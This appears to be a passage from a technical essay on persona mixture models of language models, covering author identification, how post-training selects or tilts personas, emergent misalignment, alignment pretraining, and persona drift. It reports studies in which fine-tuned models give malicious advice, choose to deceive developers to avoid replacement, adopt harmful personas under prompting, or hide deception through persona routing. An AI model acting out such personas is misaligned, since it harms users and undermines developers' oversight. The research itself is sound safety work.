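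Stevens's jiu-jitsu passage is a good example of identifying an author without a familiar subject. The passage may still reveal a great deal about its author, such as British habits of phrasing or a taste for careful parentheses, and a model could combine these clues with the question, which only a certain kind of person would ask. The mixture theory does not distinguish between evidence from subject and evidence from style. The distinction matters for personas, because a model that knows only what a person writes about could not imitate that person's style.

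Desai and colleagues gave Opus a Reddit username and a forum and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked Opus, in a fresh prompt, who had written the comments. Opus attributed at least one imitation to the right user for 45% of the 166 users it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 users it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. The model evidently uses some of the same knowledge to recognise a writer and to imitate one, although human readers might not find the imitations convincing.

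### Holding a belief and reporting it

The theory concerns the probabilities a model gives to the next token. An answer to "Who wrote this?" is only indirect evidence about those probabilities, because post-training can change what the model reports without changing what it has inferred. In Stevens's tests, Claude claimed not to know who he was and often insisted it could not do the task, yet it reliably named him from his writing.

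Desai and colleagues tested how the setting affects a single model by giving Fable the same 500 Reddit comments through the API and through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the other tools disabled. Asked a short, direct question, Fable named the right user for 157 comments through the API and for 22 through Claude Code, where it mostly declined to answer. With a longer prompt that asked for detailed observations first, the numbers were 181 and 145. Testing only the short question in Claude Code would therefore have greatly underestimated Fable's ability to identify writers.

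This makes the failures of Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, hard to interpret. On prompts very close to the ones that had identified Stevens, the new model refused much more often, and none of its guesses was right. Another blogger, whom it had identified from a different text, had to persuade it over four turns before it offered any names, and his was not among the first twenty. Anthropic may have trained the model to avoid such guesses, or the model may have become worse at them. The refusals suggest the first explanation, but the wrong answers would suggest the second if the model was trying to help. The high scores of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 show only that any loss was temporary.

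Stated confidence is not a reliable measure of posterior weight either. On the public texts, Fable was underconfident, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, had an average confidence of 43% but was right only 5% of the time. Confidence is still useful for ranking Fable's answers, since those given at least 25% were right 87% of the time.

The explanations are even less reliable as a guide to how a model reached its answer. According to The Argument, Claude justified its guess about the film review by saying that effective altruists, whose movement Piper has written about, famously love the film. Piper doubts that they do. Desai and colleagues found that 96% of the checkable facts in several models' explanations were true, but a model may cite a true fact about an author that played no part in its guess.

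More reasoning before the answer can also improve accuracy. For Reddit users that Fable had rated only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, while for very familiar users it stayed near 90%. A single question answered quickly can therefore miss knowledge that the model has stored but does not readily retrieve.

The best evidence would come from predictions made without asking the model about identity. A researcher could give a base model an unsigned post followed by the words "Posted by" and read off the probability of each name. One suggestive case comes from a post-trained model. The Finnish blogger showed Opus 4.7 three paragraphs he had written and asked it only to guess the writer's native language, and the model mentioned him by name as someone who writes in exactly that way.

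## What post-training does to the mixture

The prior weights discussed so far come from the training corpus alone. Post-training has to make one kind of speaker dominate, because an assistant that answered each question in the voice of a random forum user would be of little use. It could do this by reweighting characters the base model can already produce, by changing the characters themselves, or by adding something that isn't a character.

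### Two claims about what changes

In the persona selection model (Marks et al., 2026), a pretrained network has learned a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the assistant in a chat transcript, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence about the assistant. If developers reinforce the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, the versions that would have answered $y$ gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the assistant can vary between conversations. Under this account, post-training can also refine the assistant's traits and teach it new skills, such as the syntax for calling an external tool.

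Marks and colleagues also describe a stricter claim, which they call the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of examples. On this view it does little more than update the weights. After training on the pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_K,y_K)$, the weight of persona $i$ would be

$$\pi_i'=\frac{\pi_i\prod_{k}P_i(y_k\mid x_k)}{\sum_j\pi_j\prod_{k}P_j(y_k\mid x_k)}.$$

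This is the update rule for posterior weights, with whole responses in place of tokens. But documents in a corpus come from many sources, whereas this update treats thousands of unrelated conversations as the work of one character, so evidence about that character adds up across them. The components $P_i$ do not change. A post-trained model would therefore do only what some persona in the base model would do. Marks and colleagues consider this view somewhat too strong for the evidence.

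### What a reward does to a mixture

Much of post-training uses rewards instead of example responses. Developers typically train a second network on people's preferences, use it to give each text $x$ a score $r(x)$, and adjust the language model to raise the average score. If the score is all that counts, the best policy is to produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward would cause it. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the base model $P$, so that the trained model $Q$ maximises

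$$J(Q)=\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P).$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured per text instead of per token, and $\beta$ is the price of each nat. To find the optimum, define

$$Q^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(x)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(Q)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,Q^*).$$

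The first term doesn't depend on $Q$, and the divergence is zero only if $Q=Q^*$, so $Q^*$ is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the likelihood.

Applying this to a mixture takes one more step. Let $P=\sum_i\pi_iP_i$, and let $A_i=\sum_xP_i(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ be the average of the reward factor over the texts of persona $i$. Then

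$$Q^*(x)=\sum_i\pi_i'\,Q_i(x),\qquad \pi_i'=\frac{\pi_iA_i}{\sum_j\pi_jA_j},\qquad Q_i(x)=\frac{P_i(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{A_i}.$$

The reward changes each persona's weight, which is selection, and it also tilts the persona itself towards texts that score well. A persona stays unchanged only if all the texts it can produce get the same reward. A reward can therefore act on two personas by selection alone only if there is no text that both can produce. If they share a text and the reward is constant within each persona, the two constants must be equal, so the odds between the personas don't change either.

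Suppose a base model contains a helper and a troll with equal weights. The helper is polite in 90% of its replies and never lies. The troll is polite in 30% of its replies, and it lies in half of its polite replies and half of its rude ones. The reward is 1 for a polite reply and 0 for a rude one, whether or not the reply contains a lie, and $\beta=0.5$. Post-training then multiplies the probability of a polite reply, relative to a rude one, by $e^2=7.39$. The average factor is $0.9\times7.39+0.1=6.75$ for the helper and $0.3\times7.39+0.7=2.92$ for the troll, so the helper's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The troll also becomes polite in $0.3\times7.39/2.92=76\%$ of its replies.

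| What earns the reward | Weight of the helper | Helper polite | Troll polite | Rude replies overall | Lies overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (base model) | 0.50 | 90% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| politeness of a single reply | 0.70 | 99% | 76% | 8% | 15% |
| average politeness over ten replies | 0.76 | 92% | 34% | 22% | 12% |
| average politeness over a very long conversation | 0.77 | 90% | 30% | 24% | 12% |

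When the reward depends on a single reply, rudeness nearly disappears, mostly because the troll has become polite. Lies, which don't affect the reward, become rarer only because the troll's weight in the mixture has fallen. Weakening the penalty makes lies only slightly rarer. As $\beta$ approaches zero, both personas become polite all the time, but the troll's weight falls only to 0.25, because a polite troll gets the same reward as a polite helper.

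When the reward depends on the average over a very long conversation, the persona practically determines the score, so the reward is almost constant within each component. Training then changes the components' weights but not the characters themselves. In this case, a weak enough penalty would eliminate the troll. Whatever the reward, training produces another mixture, and by the martingale result, the model's own text should settle on the troll as often as its new weight implies.

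The example suggests that we can tell the two effects apart in real models by looking at behaviour that nobody rewarded. Selection changes this behaviour too, because a persona gains or loses weight together with all its habits. Tilting mainly changes the rewarded behaviour.

The formula describes the optimum, and training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as simply stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training.

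### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for selection is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behavior far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

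Rewards had the same effect as examples. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains no malicious text to imitate. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or the names of characters that people use to get around a chatbot's rules.

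Marks and colleagues explain the effect by asking what sort of person would give the trained response. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. Training on insecure code can therefore favor a malicious persona, even if carelessness is a more common cause of such code. Suppose the assistant is a competent programmer with probability 98%, a careless one with probability 1.9% and a malicious one with probability 0.1%, and that they write a flaw into 1%, 30% and 60% of their answers. After one flawed answer, the careless programmer has a weight of 35% and the malicious one only 4%. After ten in a row, the malicious programmer has 98%, because he is twice as likely as the careless one to write each flaw.

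A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. When the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the same insecure answers no longer make the model broadly misaligned. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. In terms of the update rule, helpful and malicious programmers are about equally likely to write insecure code when asked for it, so the answer provides almost no evidence about which one is the assistant. A theory that considered only which responses the model learned to produce would not predict this difference.

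In a similar experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. The bird names are evidence about when the writer lived, and the number of states follows from that.

The strict conditioning view fits less well quantitatively. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 answers with insecure code, and trained it on secure code. About 120 secure examples reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. If evidence simply added up, each secure answer would have to count about 50 times as much as an insecure one. The reversal was probably fast because an example changes a network very little once the network predicts it well, so most of the insecure answers probably added almost nothing.

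Correct health advice worked nearly as well as secure code, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The general malice and the habit of writing insecure code therefore changed separately, which is easier to explain if training changes traits than if it swaps one complete character for another.

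### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for pretraining text, then used it to compare the post-trained model before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment.

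The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. The feature's activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A persona that has gained some weight in the mixture, but not enough to appear in a few dozen test answers, would produce this pattern.

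Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce more errors. Training on obviously wrong advice activated the feature for sarcasm in fiction more strongly than training on subtly wrong advice did, and it led to more absurd answers. So training changes several traits by different amounts, depending on the data, rather than making a single villainous persona dominant.

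*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended these results to four open models. Steering a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Retraining a model without such stories would test more directly whether they matter.

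A model's state before fine-tuning also seems to influence the outcome, as we would expect if fine-tuning updates a prior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could predict a model's alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from its activations on the evaluation prompts before fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which connect the effects of training with the effects of a prompt. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the procedure starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy. It collects activations from text that shows the trait and from text that doesn't, and subtracts the averages:

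$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}}.$$

Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations strengthens the trait if $\alpha$ is positive and weakens it if $\alpha$ is negative. Researchers can also use $v$ to monitor the trait without changing the activations.

Marks and colleagues point out that system prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning all shift a model along the same vectors. Since a prompt works by conditioning, they take this as a sign that training does too. The vectors also break down into features that are active on pretraining text. The "evil" vector, for example, divides into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Even the Assistant Axis, the direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters, exists in base models.

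This is good evidence that post-training reuses what the model learned in pretraining. It is weaker evidence for selection over tilting, because a shift along a "rude" direction could mean that rude characters have gained weight (selection) or that every character has become a little ruder (tilting). If a network represents writers as points in a space of traits, the two may not differ much inside it.

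### Descriptions of AI in the pretraining text

If post-training updates a prior, changing the prior should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The AI systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

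They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to avoid replacement. Some scenarios matched the synthetic documents, and others covered topics the researchers had written no documents about.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
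|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between responses. Given a system prompt to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Pretraining text about AI therefore still influences the assistant after post-training.

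However, the prior is not simply the proportion of misaligned AI systems in the text a model has read. If it were, going from 45% to 51% would take new misaligned examples equal to about 12% of the existing descriptions of AI, while going from 45% to 9% would take four times as many new aligned examples as there were existing descriptions. That would require about 33 times as many aligned examples as misaligned ones, but the two sets of synthetic documents were almost the same size. The measurement may exaggerate the asymmetry, because a model that didn't understand the scenarios and chose at random would also score about 50%.

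The timing of the documents also mattered, though it should not matter to an ideal predictor either. A model trained on the well-behaved documents only in the last 1% of base-model training received about a tenth as many of them, yet after post-training it made misaligned choices 15% of the time, close to the 13% for a model trained on them throughout. Like the fast reversal of emergent misalignment, this suggests that recent data influences networks more than it would under Bayes' rule.

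One result contradicts the simplest version of conditioning. After post-training, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. If two models have the same personas with different prior weights, the same evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor in both, so the model with higher odds of a misaligned persona must still have higher odds afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes the behaviour easier for post-training to target. In mixture terms, the extra documents may have taught the network to distinguish the two kinds of AI more sharply, so that each later example provided more evidence. Post-training would still be selecting between components, but the added text would have changed those components. When the researchers added such documents late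 in training, the increase in misalignment persisted.

Alignment pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment. This is unsurprising given the update rule, because going from 45% to 9% changes the log-odds by 2.1 nats, and a few dozen training examples at 0.1 nats each would cancel that change.

### A coin that lands the right way up

Some behaviour of post-trained models is hard to explain by selecting an assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide which task to give it. If the coin landed heads, the model would calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice. If it landed tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

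Across 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and different pairings of tasks and coin sides, the post-trained model systematically gave a higher probability to the side paired with the task it prefers in other tests. The base model usually gave each side about 50%. The assistant's preferences don't affect how a user's coin lands, so a predictor that had only learned what the assistant is like should also have given even odds.

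Reward tilting would produce this kind of bias if the model had written whole conversations during training. The optimum multiplies the probability of each text by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so it makes every earlier word that leads to a high reward more likely, including words in the user's turn. The odds of heads would then be

$$\frac{Q^*(\text{heads})}{Q^*(\text{tails})}=\frac{P(\text{heads})}{P(\text{tails})}\times\frac{\mathbb E_P[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{heads}]}{\mathbb E_P[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{tails}]}.$$

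To turn even odds into 88 to 1, the rewards after heads would have to exceed those after tails by about $4.5\beta$. But post-training normally reinforces only the assistant's responses, with the user's words already given, so the formula does not apply directly. The network would also need to generalise from the assistant's turns to the user's.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changes the subject when it has to continue a list of instructions for producing anthrax, even outside a chat. In most other contexts, post-trained models still behave much like base models. When the researchers left out the usual chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook file and completed the file.

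Research on skills provides separate evidence against pure selection. Marks and colleagues cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), whose small pretrained models seem to have acquired new abilities when fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles. But they also cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, which suggests that some skills are hard to teach in post-training.

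Under the reward formula, the difference between drawing out a skill and creating one is a matter of degree. The optimal model cannot produce a text to which the base model gives zero probability, but a network's probabilities are rarely exactly zero. If the base model solves a puzzle one time in a million, the optimal model solves it half the time when the reward for a solution is $13.8\beta$ higher than for a failure. However, training would first have to find a solution, and at that rate it might never do so.

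Most of a model's internal features carry over from pretraining. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often concern refusals, false information or the markers that separate turns in a chat. The true share of new features could be higher, since those that post-training builds from scratch may be harder for researchers to interpret.

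### What might lie outside the persona

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains, and they describe a range of views. In the shoggoth view, at one end, the network is an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the assistant as a mask. In the operating system view, at the other end, the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters it simulates have goals. The strict conditioning view implies a strict form of the operating system view. A looser form allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks certain content.

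The router falls between the two. It is a simple mechanism that post-training might create for choosing between personas. In the paper's example, the character Alice knows about events up to 2025 and the character Bob only up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the system as a whole misleads the user even though neither character lies.

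In a mixture, a router leaves each persona $P_i$ unchanged but changes how the weights $\rho_i$ are set, so that they depend on what earned a reward in training and no longer follow from Bayes' rule. A test that looked for signs of deception only within the active persona could miss a problem in the weights.

The assistant may also be played by an actor, a second persona that may distort the part for its own reasons. Or the author or narrative may lead to an outcome the assistant does not intend, as when a good character slowly becomes corrupt. Since a component corresponds to the simulated author, selecting a pleasant assistant does not determine which stories about pleasant assistants remain in the mixture.

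The coin flip is compatible with several of these views. The network itself might have acquired preferences, the narrative might be one in which things go well for the assistant, or the assistant's traits might have carried over to the user. Marks and colleagues do not think current evidence settles the question. They expect much more post-training could weaken the case for the persona selection model, although they had not noticed it becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

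### How much the range of speakers narrows

If post-training shifts most of the weight to an assistant persona, the model should become worse at imitating everyone else. Kang and colleagues, in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, tested this by comparing open base models with their post-trained versions. Each model wrote the next human turn in 1,024 Reddit threads, eight times per thread.

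The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, the effective number of different meanings among the eight continuations. It is 1 if all eight mean the same thing and 8 if they are all unrelated. They also measured how well each model predicted what the person had actually written. The last column of the table shows the post-trained model's extra loss, calculated from those predictions.

| Model | Vendi score, base | Vendi score, post-trained | Extra loss on the human's words (nats per token) |
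|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.2 | 5.1 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 4.8 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.4 | 4.1 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 4.4 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.3 | 3.3 | 1.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.19 |

Post-training reduced the variety score in every pair, by between a fifth and a half. This score does not measure the number of speakers, since eight statements can come from one person or from eight, whether or not they differ. The text also became less like what people write. On MAUVE, which measures the similarity between two collections of text and where 1 means indistinguishable, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 against real Reddit comments and the post-trained models scored 0.41 to 0.90.

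Some of the change seems to come from the assistant's habits persisting when the model plays someone else. In a travel-planning task, the models played a traveller with a private list of preferences. Human travellers mentioned 0.9 preferences per message on average, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. When the other speaker opened by asking how the traveller was, the traveller played by a base model just said it was doing great, while the one played by a post-trained model asked for places with outdoor seating and COVID precautions.

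The extra loss helps distinguish selection from tilting. Suppose post-training changed only the weights, and no persona's weight given the thread fell by more than a factor of $F$. Then the probability of any continuation could not fall by more than a factor of $F$, so the extra loss on a whole comment would be at most $\ln F$, however long the comment. For a 40-token comment, Mistral's extra loss is about 9 nats, which would require some personas' weights to have fallen by a factor of at least about 8,000. That is believable for a model that has to speak as an assistant nearly all the time. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives 75 nats, or a factor of more than $10^{32}$. Post-training is much more likely to have changed how this model portrays ordinary people, and not just how often it does so.

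Part of the loss may come from the prompts, because the base models continued the thread while the post-trained models were told to simulate a user. Researchers could separate this effect from that of post-training by giving both models of a pair the same plain text and measuring the extra loss at each position. Under pure selection, the extra loss should shrink towards zero as the text provides more evidence about its writer, whereas a tilted character should keep predicting that writer badly to the end.

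## Character stability in long conversations

Suppose a system prompt tells a chatbot to be a pirate, and it starts in character. If sources never switch, every in-character reply is evidence for the pirate persona, so the persona should become harder to dislodge as the conversation goes on. The share of conversations still in character should stay constant on average, because posterior weights are martingales when a model samples its own text. If users keep asking about life at sea, the share should rise.

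If sources can switch, the share should fall and then level off. Let $a$ be the chance per reply that the pirate gives way to the ordinary assistant, and $b$ the chance of the reverse. After $t$ replies, the pirate is speaking with probability

$$\frac{b}{a+b}+\frac{a}{a+b}\,(1-a-b)^t.$$

With $a=0.02$ and $b=0.005$, this is 62% after 25 replies, 43% after 50 and 26% after 100, approaching 20%. About a paragraph of contrary text is still enough to overturn the character if the predictor allows for even rare switches.

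### A direction for the assistant

Measuring drift requires some way to tell how far a model has moved from its usual character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, derived one from the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and answered 240 questions under five different system prompts per role. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that were out of character and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is

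$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}},$$

the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average over the roles it fully plays.

In the models' activations, Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which roles differ most runs from bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers. This direction closely resembles the axis in all three models, and the assistant sits almost at its end. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, which fits a space of shared traits better than a list of separate characters.

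Steering along the axis changes how the model identifies itself. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from. It normally named the company that developed it, but when they steered it away from the assistant, it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues also added the axis to the activations of two base models while the models completed the phrase "My job is to". The completions mentioned more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from the pretraining text and later acquire traits such as being an AI.

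Role-play also activates some of the same internal features as storytelling. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines features that are almost inactive when a model answers as the assistant, more active when it plays a role, and most active when it writes a story. Steering with these features moved the model between the assistant and its roles. If a model partly treats role-play as fiction, it may also predict that speakers will take turns and characters will change, as they do in fiction.

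### Conversations that move a model

Lu and colleagues then tracked the three models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. Other language models played the users. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing. They drifted steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious, although nobody had asked them to play a role.

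A numerical summary of the latest user message's meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, and less on where the model was before. A source that can switch would behave this way.

However, a model with a long memory could produce the same two numbers. The messages in a therapy conversation resemble each other, so the latest one also indicates what the earlier ones were like. And if the messages hardly change, most of the change between consecutive replies is noise. A better test would give the model the same message after different conversation histories.

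In one of their case studies, a user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. The user then asked practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's position returned to the assistant's normal range. When the user next made a harmful request, for a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns. A few turns of ordinary text had largely undone the persona, though this is only one conversation.

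### Limiting the movement

If leaving the assistant's usual range causes bad behaviour, preventing the movement should reduce it. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which sets a minimum $\tau$ for the component of the activations $h$ along the axis (here $v$ has length 1):

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\ 0).$$

If the component is 2 and the minimum is 5, the rule adds $3v$. If the component is already 7, nothing changes. The researchers applied the rule at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the minimum, $\tau$, near the assistant's average.

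Without capping, prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the figures probably overstate its benefits somewhat. They replayed a conversation in which Qwen had encouraged a user's delusion that they had discovered a new kind of mind. With capping, Qwen hedged and suggested healthier behaviour.

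In mixture terms, capping overrides the model's inference about which persona is speaking and keeps it near the assistant, however strong the evidence in the text for another persona. But distance from the assistant is only a rough measure of danger, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from it and the demon gave more harmful answers.

### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran the longest test of assigned personas, reported in *Persistent Personas?*. They gave seven models eight fictional characters to play, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in half of the dialogues and asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe, in the other half. To measure change without disturbing the dialogues, they cut copies of each one off at ten points and added test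 questions at the end of each copy.

The models' knowledge of the character, their style and their consistency all declined, and they declined faster when the user wanted help. The characters' measured personality traits moved towards those of the same model with no persona, and by the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to hurt someone at the start of the conversation but refused the same question after 102 rounds.

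This is hard to reconcile with a source that never switches, particularly in the interviews, where the questions and the earlier answers both favour the character. The return to a default fits the switching formula if the assistant is the more persistent of the two characters. No evidence had dropped out of the context, since the longest dialogue had 110,000 tokens and its model had room for 262,000.

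The decline has other possible explanations. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the effect of the persona description. A network that attends less to its opening instructions could decline in the same way without inferring that the speaker has changed. They also used greedy sampling, to which the martingale argument does not apply. Even a small preference for the assistant's phrasing could then determine the choice at every step. Larger models declined less, but still significantly.

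If a model tends to return to its default assistant character, fine-tuning should keep a persona more stable than prompting does, because it changes the weights to favour the persona. *Point of Order* (2025) compares prompted and fine-tuned personas in long simulations of civic meetings. On one measure of the persona, fine-tuning reduced the average change between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080, with reductions in 12 of 18 comparisons.

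### Early shifts and quick resets

Coding agents work for hours without anyone assigning them a persona. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly of programming. At several points in a session, they copied it, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. This comparison keeps the last message the same and varies the history, which is close to the test that the regression on user messages lacked.

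A Claude model said it had no favourite programming language after reading filler text, but chose Python after a real session. Ding and colleagues had another model rate how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. They compared 23 models on one session, and 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after the filler.

The difference was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. It persisted after compaction, in which the agent's software condenses earlier text to save space. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had about the same effect, so the model was responding to the kind of text rather than the accumulated history of one character. The evidence against accumulation is weaker than the length of the sessions suggests, because Ding and colleagues report a context of about 30,000 characters, and the models may therefore have received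 a similar amount of text early and late in a session.

A single short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the expected style restored the usual behaviour in nearly all the models tested. Suppose the preceding 30,000 characters are about 7,500 tokens, and each token gives 0.01 nats of evidence for the new manner. A predictor that doesn't allow for a change of source would accumulate 75 nats, and a 100-token exchange would have to supply 0.75 nats per token to cancel them. If the predictor allows for one switch per thousand tokens, the accumulated evidence is capped at about 6.9 nats, and the same exchange needs only about 0.07 nats per token. However, control exchanges suggested that much of the effect was a general reset of style, so the genre may have changed rather than the character.

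Evidence from another kind of task also suggests that drift levels off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had language models play customers with a fixed goal and compared the models' predictions at each turn with those of GPT-4.1. Over about ten turns, the divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing. Reminders of the goal lowered the divergence, and for Llama 3.1 8B they reduced the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6.

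Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a force pulling the model back, because high divergence tends to be followed by a decrease. That pattern is weak evidence of a force, since it would also appear if the divergence at each turn were independent noise around a constant. Another limitation is that the study measures loyalty to a goal, which a model could lose while its character stays the same.

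### Where models end up when they talk to themselves

A calibrated predictor that writes both sides of a conversation should settle on different characters in different runs, each as often as its starting weight implies. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. The conversations began alike, but each model's replies moved towards a region of its own. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, the replies ended in similar regions each time.

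So either one way of speaking had nearly all the weight from the start, or the models have consistent biases that add up over a conversation. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. A calibrated predictor would have to give that ending a probability above 90% from the first message.

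How distinct the regions are is less certain. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance is

$$\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2+W_A+W_B,$$

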